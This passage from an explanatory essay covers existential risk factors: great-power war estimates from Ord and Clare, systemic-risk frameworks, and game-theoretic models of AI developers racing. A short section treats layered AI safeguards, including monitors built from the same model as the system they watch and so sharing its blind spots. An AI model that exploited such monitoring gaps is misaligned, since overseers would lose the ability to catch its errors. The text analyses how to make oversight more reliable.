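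Countercyclical buffers are meant to weaken the feedback. Regulators make banks hold extra capital in a boom, usually up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, and let them use it in a slump. In the example above, a bank with spare capital would not have to sell $19 of assets after a 1% fall, so $f$ would be smaller.

Some of the best evidence comes from Spain, which in 2000 began making banks set money aside in good years. *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (Gabriel Jiménez, Steven Ongena and colleagues, 2017) compared banks that the rules affected to different degrees. During the crisis, an extra percentage point of buffer was associated with about 9 percentage points more credit to firms, and the firms kept more of their workers. The rules did less to restrain lending in the boom, because firms could borrow from less affected banks. The buffers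 were also far too small for Spain's property crash, and in 2012 the country borrowed about €41 billion from Europe's rescue fund to prop up its banks.

The pandemic was a less useful test. The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020 and lending held up, but the government was guaranteeing business loans at the same time. Many other regulators, including the American ones, had never raised theirs above zero, so they had nothing to release. On this evidence, buffers help in a slump if regulators were willing to build them up during the boom, when they look least necessary.

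### Layers of protection in AI

AI developers also rely on layers of safeguards. A company might test a model before release, train it to refuse dangerous requests, run a second system to monitor it, and have staff review whatever the monitor flags. If each layer misses one problem in twenty and the misses are independent, three such layers together miss one in 8,000.

If competitive pressure weakens every layer, multiplying the layers' average failure rates overstates safety. The pressure is more like the slump than the fire at Browns Ferry, since it makes each layer less reliable without disabling all of them. Suppose pressure applies a fifth of the time, and each of three layers has the same failure rates as the mortgages, 17% under pressure and 2% otherwise. Each layer then fails 5% of the time on average, but all three fail together about once in 1,000 times, eight times as often as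 multiplying the averages suggests.

The error is larger if the company measured its failure rates in calm conditions. Multiplying those rates for three layers that each fail 2% of the time gives a chance of one in 125,000 that all three fail together. If each layer failed 17% of the time during a race, the chance would then be about one in 200. Constant pressure creates no correlation, so the company could multiply failure rates measured under it unless the layers had something else in common. If pressure weakened one layer and strengthened another, multiplying their average rates would overstate the chance of both failing together.

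The layers often have something else in common. For example, a monitor built from the same model as the system it watches may be prone to the same mistakes and so overlook them. Using a different model would help, though possibly less than one might expect, as the pumps at Sequoyah showed.

Reactor engineers dealt with shared causes mostly by separating the safeguards. The equivalent in AI would be to give at least one layer to people whose jobs and budgets don't depend on the launch date, such as outside testers with the power to delay a release. This would also work against other shared causes, such as an overconfident chief executive. It would fail if the testers came under the same pressure, for instance because a government wanted its own country's developers to win. Racing may also increase the number of dangerous models that reach the safeguards, and separating the safeguards wouldn't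 prevent that.

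## War between great powers as a factor in existential risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or anything else that would permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential. None has happened yet, so researchers have to rely on judgement, and their estimates are much weaker than those for reactors or mortgages, which can draw on counts of failed pumps or defaults. But they have thought carefully about how to score a condition that makes many disasters more likely. Their standard example is war between great powers, which is also the closest precedent for race dynamics because in both cases rivals take risks that they would avoid if they trusted one another.

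### Ord's measure

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes existential risks from existential risk factors. An asteroid impact is an existential risk because it could destroy humanity by itself. A risk factor raises the probability of existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one alone. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Existential risk factor* also defines a security factor, which lowers that probability.

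Ord measures a factor's contribution as the difference between the probability of catastrophe at the factor's present level and the probability at its minimum. In Pearl's notation for interventions, with $X$ for existential catastrophe and $f$ for the level of the factor, this is

$$P(X \mid do(f_{\text{now}})) - P(X \mid do(f_{\text{min}}))$$

Dividing the difference by the total probability of catastrophe gives what epidemiologists call an attributable fraction, with the minimum as the comparison level.

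Ord applied this to war in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a 2020 interview with a careers advice organisation. Suppose that pressing a button could rule out great-power war for the next century. Ord thinks this would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts the total risk at one in six, so the threat of great-power war contributes about one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. These are some of his other estimates for the century:

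| | Contribution to existential risk |
|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Great-power war, as a factor | 1 in 60 |
| Climate change, as a factor | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Climate change, directly | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war, directly | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

Great-power war contributes more to existential risk than several of the direct risks do, and Toby Ord also puts the risk from asteroids far below 1%. Yet he told 80,000 Hours that people who worry about existential risk tend to admire anyone working on asteroids, but hardly think of someone easing tension between China and America as part of their group.

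The rows can't be added together because they overlap. Most nuclear wars, for example, would presumably also be great-power wars. The figure of a tenth is also a guess, and it depends on what the button does. If one state conquered the world, there would be no great-power wars either, but Ord plainly doesn't mean that kind of peace.

Ord's discussion of climate change shows that slightly increasing a large risk can easily matter more than greatly increasing a small one. People often fear that extreme warming would leave humanity unable to survive a pandemic, but Ord finds it hard to make such scenarios add much risk. If there were a one in 20 chance of extreme warming, and it made an existential natural pandemic ten times as likely, the warming would add less than 0.005 percentage points of risk, because the usual chance of such a pandemic is only one in 10,000. If the ordinary strain of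 dealing with climate change raised the existential risk from engineered pandemics by just a tenth, it would add about 0.3 points, nearly 70 times as much.

### Clare's model of war

In 2022, Stephen Clare published a more detailed model covering the United States, China, India and Russia, having done most of the work on it at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors. Clare estimated a 35% chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100, a 10% chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War, and a 1 to 2% chance of an existential disaster through war.

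History alone would suggest war is more likely. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a later profile by Clare, notes that there have been about two great-power wars per century over the past 500 years. At a steady 2% a year, the chance of another before 2100 would be about 80%. Nuclear deterrence, trade and the spread of democracy may have lowered the risk since 1945, but even at the same rate there would be a 20% chance of going 80 years without one, so the long peace could also be luck.

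The 2022 model has three groups of pathways to catastrophe. In one, tension between great powers makes other risks worse without any fighting. In another, a war itself causes the catastrophe. The third covers what might happen after a war that humanity survives.

Among the dangers of the war itself, Clare considers existing nuclear weapons and weapons not yet invented. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, so a war would have to be more than 30 times as severe to kill everyone. Nuclear weapons might do this by causing a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Clare puts the chance that a large nuclear exchange would cause a severe nuclear winter at perhaps 5%, and even that would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe.

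Nearly all the danger in the model comes from future weapons. Clare estimates each step twice, once for a century with a great-power war and once for a century without one.

| Step | With a war | Without a war |
|---|---|---|
| States develop transformative new weapons | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Somebody deploys them | 30–70% | 5–30% |
| Their deployment leads to existential catastrophe | 0.5–25% | 0.1–15% |

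Taking 50% for the first step and the middle of each other range, the chance of catastrophe is 3.19% with a war and 0.66% without. If war has a 35% chance, the overall figure is

$$0.35 \times 3.19\% + 0.65 \times 0.66\% \approx 1.5\%$$

This is in the middle of Clare's range. But 0.66% would remain even if there were no war, so on Ord's measure war would contribute only about 0.9 percentage points. Using midpoints also hides a great deal of uncertainty. The chance of catastrophe in a century with a war is below 0.1% using the low end of each range and almost 9% using the high end.

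After a war, a victorious state might use surveillance to impose its values on the world permanently. Clare gives a 1% chance that a war leads to global totalitarian rule and a 1% chance that such rule could never end, for a combined chance of one in 10,000. This pathway can make it unclear whether a policy helps, because a country that cuts its own military budget may reduce tension but also make a worse government more likely to win if war comes anyway.

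Clare also puts the chance that a second disaster would kill all the survivors at about one in 10,000. One reader objected that a devastated world might instead recover and then mishandle a dangerous new technology. Clare conceded that it was questionable to assume people would face such decisions only after rebuilding civilisation.

### Extrapolating from past wars

Clare's profile for 80,000 Hours cites the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who fitted a curve to battle deaths in wars since 1816. The median war in that dataset killed 8,000 soldiers, but a few very large wars raise the average to 334,000. Extending the curve implies that each new war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction, or about 1.5% over 50 wars. Clare thinks this estimate is too high, partly because leaders would have strong reasons to stop fighting long before everyone was dead.

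*Can a war cause human extinction*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that extending such a curve often greatly overestimates the risk, because beyond some size the frequency of wars usually falls faster than the curve implies. Its preferred estimate is roughly one extinction-level war in 16 trillion years. In the comments, someone who had published higher figures accepted that those were probably too high, but thought the new estimate was so small that "something must be going wrong". Past wars can't settle the matter, because the estimates differ mainly over wars far larger than any on record. Past wars also provide little evidence about weapons that don't exist yet, from which Clare expects most of the danger.

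### Tension without war

Clare's calculation excludes the first group of pathways, international tension short of war. This group most resembles a technology race, since developers and states can race without going to war.

Tension between great powers could increase existential risk by making it harder for countries to cooperate against pandemics or agree on rules for new technologies. It could also make governments hurry to develop dangerous weapons, which they might use by accident. But in a divided world, countries might not all make the same policy mistake, and frightened governments may invest in defences that also protect against accidents. Clare was too uncertain about the size of these effects to include them, and could not rule out that tension lowers risk overall.

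In the table above, Clare uses the same probability of inventing new weapons whether or not there is a war, and tension has no direct effect on invention in the model. If calmer relations lowered that probability from 50% to 40%, the overall risk would fall from 1.5% to 1.2%, even if war remained just as likely. But if calmer governments also neglected their defences, so that any new weapon was a quarter more likely to cause a catastrophe once deployed, the risk would return to 1.5%.

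The later 80,000 Hours profile is more confident that tension is harmful. Its examples come mostly from the Cold War, when the global number of nuclear warheads rose from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union also kept developing biological weapons for years after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them, and some accidentally escaped from its laboratories. These cases show that tension can do serious damage without a war between the rivals, but they are weaker evidence about its net effect, because the same rivals also set up a hotline and agreed to limit missile defences. The profile still doesn't quantify the risk from tension, since its estimate of 0.05 to 2% for the coming century covers only catastrophes that war causes directly.

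Clare noted in 2022 that the 1 to 2% estimate fitted well with Ord's 1.7 points. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Ord's figure includes the benefits of better cooperation and fewer weapons, whereas Clare's omits most of the effects of peacetime tension. If both were accurate for what they measured, peacetime tension would add little risk, but neither is precise enough to show that. Leaving a pathway out of the total in effect counts its risk as zero, though Clare did not think it was zero.

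Ord's button, which would make war between great powers impossible, might not stop an AI race. Generals would have less reason to hurry, but companies would still want to beat each other to market.

### Risk from inside the system

Several academics whom Clare consulted disliked the model, partly because its arrows run only one way. Tension can lead to new weapons, but new weapons can also change the level of tension. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, offer a broader framework for such interactions. They argue that much of the risk of global catastrophe comes from hazards and vulnerabilities that arise within the world's economic, political and technological system. Nuclear weapons and advanced AI are hazards of this kind because people create them, unlike asteroids.

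The paper's framework separates a hazard from a vulnerability, which determines how much damage the hazard does. Trade links, for example, help a country with a bad harvest but can also spread a large failure. The paper compares this to tying together 100 ladders that lean against a wall. Each ladder is less likely to fall, but if they fall, they all fall at once. Amplification is the process by which the damage grows, as when one container ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade.

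The framework also includes latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. For instance, if countries were cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere and suddenly stopped, temperatures would rise very quickly. A war could stop the spraying, even if it did little other damage to the climate.

Arnscheidt and colleagues attribute the creation of hazards partly to the incentives of the few actors responsible. Nine states have nuclear weapons and a handful of companies lead the AI race, and each can believe that it is acting sensibly given what the others do. They also object to lists of "existential risks" for confusing hazards with risk, and suggest thinking of one overall risk to which many things contribute.

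That is a better description than a flat list, but it makes it harder to decide what to do first. The paper does not estimate how much each contribution matters, and it acknowledges that its framework is not a complete causal model. It also warns that talking about a system can obscure the responsibility of particular people. The term "upstream" had this effect once writers forgot the people in the metaphor who were pushing others into the river.

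### Stresses and triggers

*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the slow stresses that weaken a system from the fast events that trigger a crisis. The Cuban Missile Crisis illustrates this. On 27 October 1962, an American reconnaissance pilot made a navigation error near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept the plane, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons went to protect it. The pilot turned back in time, but the error could have started a war because it happened at the height of the crisis. In a calmer year it would probably have been a diplomatic embarrassment.

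Stresses are easier to monitor than triggers because they develop over years, whereas nobody can predict a trigger such as a pilot getting lost. *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) identifies 14 stresses, including shifts in power between states and the spread of AI, and lists the systems each one affects. A stress can be a common cause of several crises if it weakens several systems. Crises can also set each other off in sequence or feed back on each other. The first crisis is then an upstream cause of the next, and relieving the original stress might come too late.

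Lawrence and colleagues criticise "trigger fixation", the habit of blaming a crisis on whatever happened just before it. In 2023, for instance, several Canadian leaders blamed a record wildfire season on lightning and campfires rather than on the conditions that let the fires spread. Lawrence and colleagues argue that if stresses keep getting worse, some trigger will almost inevitably occur.

This argument is persuasive for forests, where lightning strikes every summer, but less so for great-power war. The Cold War produced many possible triggers but ended without such a war. If a period of tension is temporary, getting safely past each incident may be enough. A hotline between leaders can help even if it doesn't improve relations, because it acts as an effect modifier, making a stray aircraft less likely to start a war.

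### Prevention, response and resilience

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg (2020) proposed another way to divide up the problem, by when a defence acts. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience helps humanity survive a global catastrophe, so extinction requires all three to fail.

Great-power rivalry could weaken all three defences against extinction: preventing a catastrophe, containing it, and surviving it. A state might develop a biological weapon, conceal an accidental release, and refuse to share food or vaccines once the disease had spread. These effects multiply, as they do when competitive pressure weakens every layer of an AI developer's safeguards. If rivalry doubled each defence's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones had failed, extinction would become eight times as likely. An analyst who considered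 only rivalry's effect on prevention would expect the risk to double.

The same arithmetic supports working on resilience, which comes last in the sequence but, like upstream measures, can help against many hazards. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of research on seven kinds of global catastrophe, including nuclear war and pandemics, finds that characteristics such as geographic isolation, self-sufficiency in food and good government often help a region cope. A food reserve could save lives after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or a pandemic without making any of them less likely.

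This approach has limits. The review finds no place that is resilient against every hazard, and even Australia, which does best across the widest range, would need continued trade and international cooperation. Some of the helpful characteristics also conflict with one another. A country that prepares to survive alone may be less useful to its neighbours, and so may weaken the response to a disaster that is still spreading.

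### Is the distinction only bookkeeping?

Critics could object that almost any direct risk is also a risk factor. Ord's estimates put climate change in both categories. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, nuclear war or a pandemic probably wouldn't kill everyone, but a civilisation that avoids them will be much better placed to deal with later threats. By that reasoning, preventing a nuclear war might reduce the risk of extinction mainly by reducing other risks.

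Ord estimates a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential, which together give a direct existential risk of 0.1%. If a nuclear war also doubled survivors' risk of an existential engineered pandemic, eliminating the chance of such a war would reduce the risk from pandemics by about 0.16 percentage points, more than the direct risk from the war.

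The objection is right that hazards and risk factors are not two separate kinds of thing. Ord's measure applies to both, since one can ask how much risk would remain if either were absent. But listing them separately helps prevent double-counting, as it does for diseases and risk factors in the Global Burden of Disease study.

Nuclear war is both a direct existential risk and a risk factor, so it should have one estimate for the catastrophes it causes directly and another for the total reduction in existential risk if it never happened. Comparing that total with only the direct estimate for racing would seriously underestimate how much racing contributes to risk.

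### Peace or a narrower problem

A factor that contributes a lot to risk is only worth working on if people can change it. Clare's profile for 80,000 Hours lists five routes from great-power conflict to existential catastrophe: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI, and other future technologies. Reducing tension could make all five less dangerous. But Clare guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times as hard as reducing a specific risk, such as a biotechnology disaster, by the same amount. If the five risks were equal and all fell in proportion to tension, a year spent on great-power relations would reduce total risk by at most half as much as a year spent on one specific risk.

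Clare calls this a very rough calculation, and the true ratio could easily be higher or lower. Part of the danger from biotechnology would remain even in a peaceful world, which weakens the case for working to reduce tension. But tension might affect a much larger risk than the one in the comparison. If AI were ten times as dangerous as biotechnology, even a modest effect on how countries develop AI could make reducing tension the higher priority.

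Ord worries that people will use risk factors to justify whatever they already wanted to do. Almost any good cause, including education, might reduce existential risk a little, and many such causes already have plenty of supporters. Many people already work on great-power relations too. Clare estimates that there are about 13,000 in American government, universities and think tanks, and therefore suggests looking for more specialized work within the field. Examples include maintaining crisis hotlines and becoming an expert in both AI policy and relations between the United States and China.

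## Models of competing AI developers

Clare couldn't say whether tension between great powers raises or lowers existential risk when it stops short of war. Economists and political scientists have studied a similar problem among AI developers using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models show how firms that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely, but also that competition makes AI safer in several situations.

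### A small race

In an invented game that illustrates the problem, $N$ firms race to build a powerful AI system, and each picks a speed $s$ between 0 and 1. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the firms' combined speed, so a firm going twice as fast as its only rival wins two times in three. But going faster leaves less time for testing, so the winner causes a disaster with probability equal to its own speed. A winner that avoids disaster gets a prize worth 1, and the other firms get 0. After a disaster, every firm gets 0.

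If the other firms' speeds add up to $T$, a firm going at speed $s$ expects to earn

$$\frac{s}{s+T}\,(1-s)$$

Going faster makes the first factor larger and the second smaller, and the firm's best speed is where the two effects balance. When no firm can do better by changing its own speed alone, the race is in what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If all the firms go equally fast, this requires $(1-2s)N = 1-s$, so

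$$s = \frac{N-1}{2N-1}$$

Whichever firm wins was going at this speed, so $s$ is also the overall risk of disaster.

| Firms | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 47% |
| Very many | approaches 50% |

In this game, both firms can end up worse off without either being reckless. Suppose both start at a speed of 1%, and each expects to earn about 0.50. By moving to 9%, one firm would win nine races in ten with little added danger, and its expected earnings would rise to 0.82. The rival's best reply to 9% is 22%, the best reply to that is 30%, and the two soon settle at 33%. Each then expects to earn only 0.33, but a firm that went back to 1% alone would almost always lose the race.

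Most of the increase in risk comes from adding a second firm. A firm with no rivals wins however slowly it goes, so it can make the risk as small as it likes. Adding one rival raises the risk to 33%, and adding three more raises it only to 44%. Merging five firms into two would therefore lower the risk by only 11 points.

### What losing costs

The danger also depends on how much better it is to win than to lose. Suppose the loser of a safe two-firm race gets a share $v$ of what the winner gets. The equilibrium becomes

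$$s = \frac{1-v}{3-v}$$

If the loser gets half as much as the winner, the risk falls from 33% to 20%. The total prize can stay fixed and be split two-thirds to one-third, because only the ratio matters. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies such a policy, in which firms promise in advance to share extraordinary profits from AI. It adds that a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster even without such a promise, perhaps because being first is worth little, or because a disaster would damage an economy the firm depends on.

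As with diseases, the share of the risk attributable to competition depends on the baseline. Competition accounts for nearly all of the 33% risk if the baseline is a single patient firm, but 40% of that risk if the baseline is a race in which the loser gets half as much as the winner.

In this game, a bigger potential disaster makes the firms slow down. If each of two firms loses $d$ in a disaster on top of the prize, the risk is $1/(3+2d)$, or about 4% when $d$ is ten times the prize. But in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race. There, firms decide when to deploy, and a catastrophe harms all of them whoever causes it. If a firm waits, its rival can impose the same risk, so the firm faces the same loss whether it deploys or waits, and the loss doesn't affect its choice. The paper also cites work by Growiec and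 Prettner in which a higher existential risk makes people more impatient, so they invest less in reducing it.

The two results differ because a firm in the small race can make its own victory safer by slowing down. Fear of a catastrophe gives a firm no reason to be cautious if its caution would only change who causes the catastrophe.

### Why firms might race toward a bad outcome

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI.

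Their first result is that when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, and the conditional doom risk, the chance of doom once somebody has achieved AGI, is higher. This isolates the effect of having more competitors better than the small race does, because adding a firm there also adds that firm's effort.

The second result is a critical market size, a number of firms above which achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that achieves it. The firms still race, because each would prefer that nobody built AGI but would rather build it than let a rival do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the winner, doom is worth −150 to every firm, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Winning is then worth −25 on average. If a rival wins, the firm faces the same even chance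 of doom with no chance of the prize, which is worth −75.

In an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda says that a firm that stays out of the race would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it "may as well participate". This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. But a person who expected AGI to be safe and very profitable would also spend billions, and might have other reasons for the warnings.

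Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the conditional doom risk also depends on the critical size. The risk falls in an industry below that size, because firms can increase safety as well as speed, and rises in one above it. A subsidy for computing power could therefore make AGI safer in an industry with few firms and more dangerous in a crowded one. Determining whether the real industry is above or below the critical size would require estimating how likely doom is and how much firms care about it, both of which are hard to measure.

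### Four policies

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider four kinds of policy, each of which can help in some conditions.

Consolidation reduces the number of firms, and therefore the share of resources they devote to speed. Its main drawback is that it centralises power, which the experts in the 2026 survey thought was slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe than competition was. A policy that replaced competition with centralised power might therefore not make anyone safer.

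Regulating resources, for example by limiting or taxing computing power, delays AGI. In an industry below the critical size, it also takes away money, some of which firms would have spent on safety. Dziuda suggests that governments first limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

Commitment devices let a firm bind itself to go slowly. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a convincing commitment should lead competitors to slow down too, and can leave every firm better off. In the small race, if one of the two firms could commit to a speed of 28% instead of 33%, its rival would slow to 32% and the risk would fall to 30%. Both firms would earn more, though the rival would gain far more. A commitment to 20% would reduce the risk to 25%, but the firm that made it would be slightly worse off. So a purely selfish firm would commit to only a modest slowdown,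 and it would need some way to convince its rival that the commitment was real.

The same reasoning implies that firms have a selfish interest in regulation. An industry-wide rule lets each firm slow down without falling behind, so their calls to slow AI development needn't be purely public-spirited.

The last policy is a public AI project that puts safety first. In the economists' model, it offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful. But in the small race, adding a public project with a fixed speed of 10% makes the two private firms speed up from 33% to 36%, and the overall risk barely changes. If the public project replaces one of the firms instead, the risk falls to 19%. Private firms in this race gain nothing if the public project succeeds safely, so they have no reason to let that happen. They might respond better if the government promised to share the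 results.

### The original model, and the trouble with knowing too much

Most of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, each development team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity", $e$, measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, $1-e$ if a rival succeeds, and 0 after a disaster, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

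Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's. The first case is the easiest to solve. Each unit of safety a team gives up raises its chance of winning by $1/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But giving up safety also adds danger in the $1/n$ of races the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added danger balance when $se/\mu = 1/n$, so the team's safety level is $s = \mu/(en)$, up to a maximum of 1.

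When $\mu$ is 2, capabilities vary over a range twice as large as the whole advantage from abandoning safety, and their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, and so, surprisingly, does more information. When teams know everybody's capability, the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 10% with a lead of 0.9 and 90% with a lead of 0.1.

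Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, weak teams take the risks and strong teams can be careful, and with more teams the winner is more likely to be a strong one. At an enmity of 0.5 and a $\mu$ of 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%. Armstrong and colleagues still don't recommend splitting teams up, because the new teams would remember one another's capabilities.

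Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, questioned the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, the chance that state $i$ beats state $j$ is

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}$$

where $k$ is capability minus safety, $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant, and $m$ is how decisive the race is. If $m$ is zero, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time when $m$ is 5 and 99% of the time when it is 50. The original model is the extreme case in which any lead, however small, is certain to win.

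More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety is more likely to be rewarded. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. States can relax if they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but they cut safety drastically if they discover that they are close. Publishing everyone's capabilities is worse than keeping them private only in a highly decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that the United States built the atomic bomb without knowing how far Germany had got, and that Einstein later regretted supporting the work, given that the Germans failed. Better information might have slowed that race.

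This makes it hard to give general advice about secrecy in AI development. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive if the new technology builds on an existing one than if researchers must search widely for an idea that works. Developers who mostly enlarge known systems would be closer to the first case. The risk is also greater if the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, because each state then bears all the disadvantages of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

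### Catching up, and safety research that backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a close race can be more or less dangerous than one with a clear leader, depending on the state that is behind. In its model, two states gradually learn more about a technology and decide whether to use it now or wait until they understand it better. If the laggard is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, it waits, and the shared risk rises if it catches up. If the laggard is very hostile and not far behind, it would rather risk using an unsafe version than lose. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the laggard no longer needs to take that risk.

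This matters for policies meant to keep a rival a little behind, such as restrictions on exports of advanced chips. Such a policy could reduce risk if it leaves the rival with no realistic chance of winning, but it could increase risk if the rival can still win by cutting corners on safety.

Stafford and colleagues also found that better safety technology can fail to reduce risk, or even increase it, because states respond by deploying more dangerous systems. In the small race, this kind of response can cancel the benefit entirely. If research halves the danger at every speed, both firms double their speed from 33% to 67%, and the risk of disaster stays at 33%. More research reduces the risk only once the firms are already going as fast as they can. If it cut the danger at each speed to a quarter of the original level, both firms would go at full speed and the risk would be 25%.

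This is one of the better arguments for acting upstream, since in the model the race undoes most of the benefit of a downstream measure. The real offset is probably smaller, because a firm may have too few chips or engineers to double its speed, and a law can require it to keep its tests even when they seem less necessary.

### Two states with a shared risk

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models the race as a single choice by each of two countries, which either develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by giving less attention to risk. The first to get AGI receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to $x$. If at least one accelerates, both lose $c$ because of the added danger.

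A country that accelerates alone gains $(0.5-x)(A-B)$ from its better chance of being first, so the outcome depends on whether this gain exceeds $c$. Suppose $A$ is 10, $B$ is 2 and $x$ is 25%, which makes the gain 2. A country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
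| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

With a cost of 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, although both would prefer to be careful together. With a cost of 3, each country should match what it expects its rival to do, so the two can still end up racing out of mistrust. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise verification, which lets each country check what the other is doing. Verification alone would not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because a country would want to accelerate even if it knew that its rival was being careful.

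The model depends heavily on the assumption that the second country to accelerate adds no danger. If it lowered both countries' payoffs by another 3, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 0 by joining in and 1 by staying careful, so racing would never be the better choice. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this change would alter the strategies. The change is quite plausible, since two hurried projects create two chances for something to go wrong.

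In a second version, countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose the shared cost is again 1 and each country sticks to one policy until the end. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, mutual caution is stable when it earns a country at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 1. Cooperation is thus harder to sustain when both sides think AGI is close. The threat of retaliation can make it easier. If countries can detect cheating and punish it by accelerating from then on, and AGI is distant enough, mutual caution is stable if it earns more each round than mutual acceleration.

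Repeating the game helps in only some models. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a game between the United States and China in which the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Repeating this game makes competition worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds existential risks that build up over time. On a causal graph, these models would add arrows from race dynamics to sabotage and war, both of which can happen without an AI system malfunctioning.

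Rivals might also trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer as long as both sides benefit from continuing it. When technological supremacy is very valuable, however, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is moderate.

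### What the models take for granted

The models show that a race can produce a dangerous level of risk without malice or error if winning is worth more than losing, safety reduces speed, and competitors choose their own safety levels. They don't show how large the effect is in AI. In the small race, changing the chance of disaster from $s$ to $s^2$, so that moderate speeds are fairly safe, lowers the two-firm risk from 33% to 20% without any change in competition. No evidence favours one formula over the other.

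The assumption that safety slows developers down may be wrong in some cases. Abraham and colleagues note that small accidents could provoke a public backlash and slow the developer that rushed. Customers may also refuse to buy an unreliable product, and regulators can make testing mandatory, as they do for new drugs.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that a first-mover advantage can cause premature deployment, especially if the firms' technologies are similar. But competition may also lead a firm to hold back so that it can learn from its rivals' experiments at their expense. Waiting is safer for the firm, but if every firm waits, none of them learns anything.

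The models also simplify the race by assuming a single finish line. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a developer that built a well-behaved AGI first would still face catastrophic misuse and the gradual build-up of smaller harms, so it would not have won in the sense the models assume. If being first is worth less than developers think, persuading them of this might slow the race without a treaty.

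Finally, in most of these models, firms know how dangerous each choice is and respond perfectly to one another. People playing a race game in a laboratory may not behave that way, and executives may not either. If two firms in the small race thought every speed was half as dangerous as it really is, both would go at 67%, and the risk of disaster would also be 67%.

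## Measured effects of competition: a laboratory race and three industries

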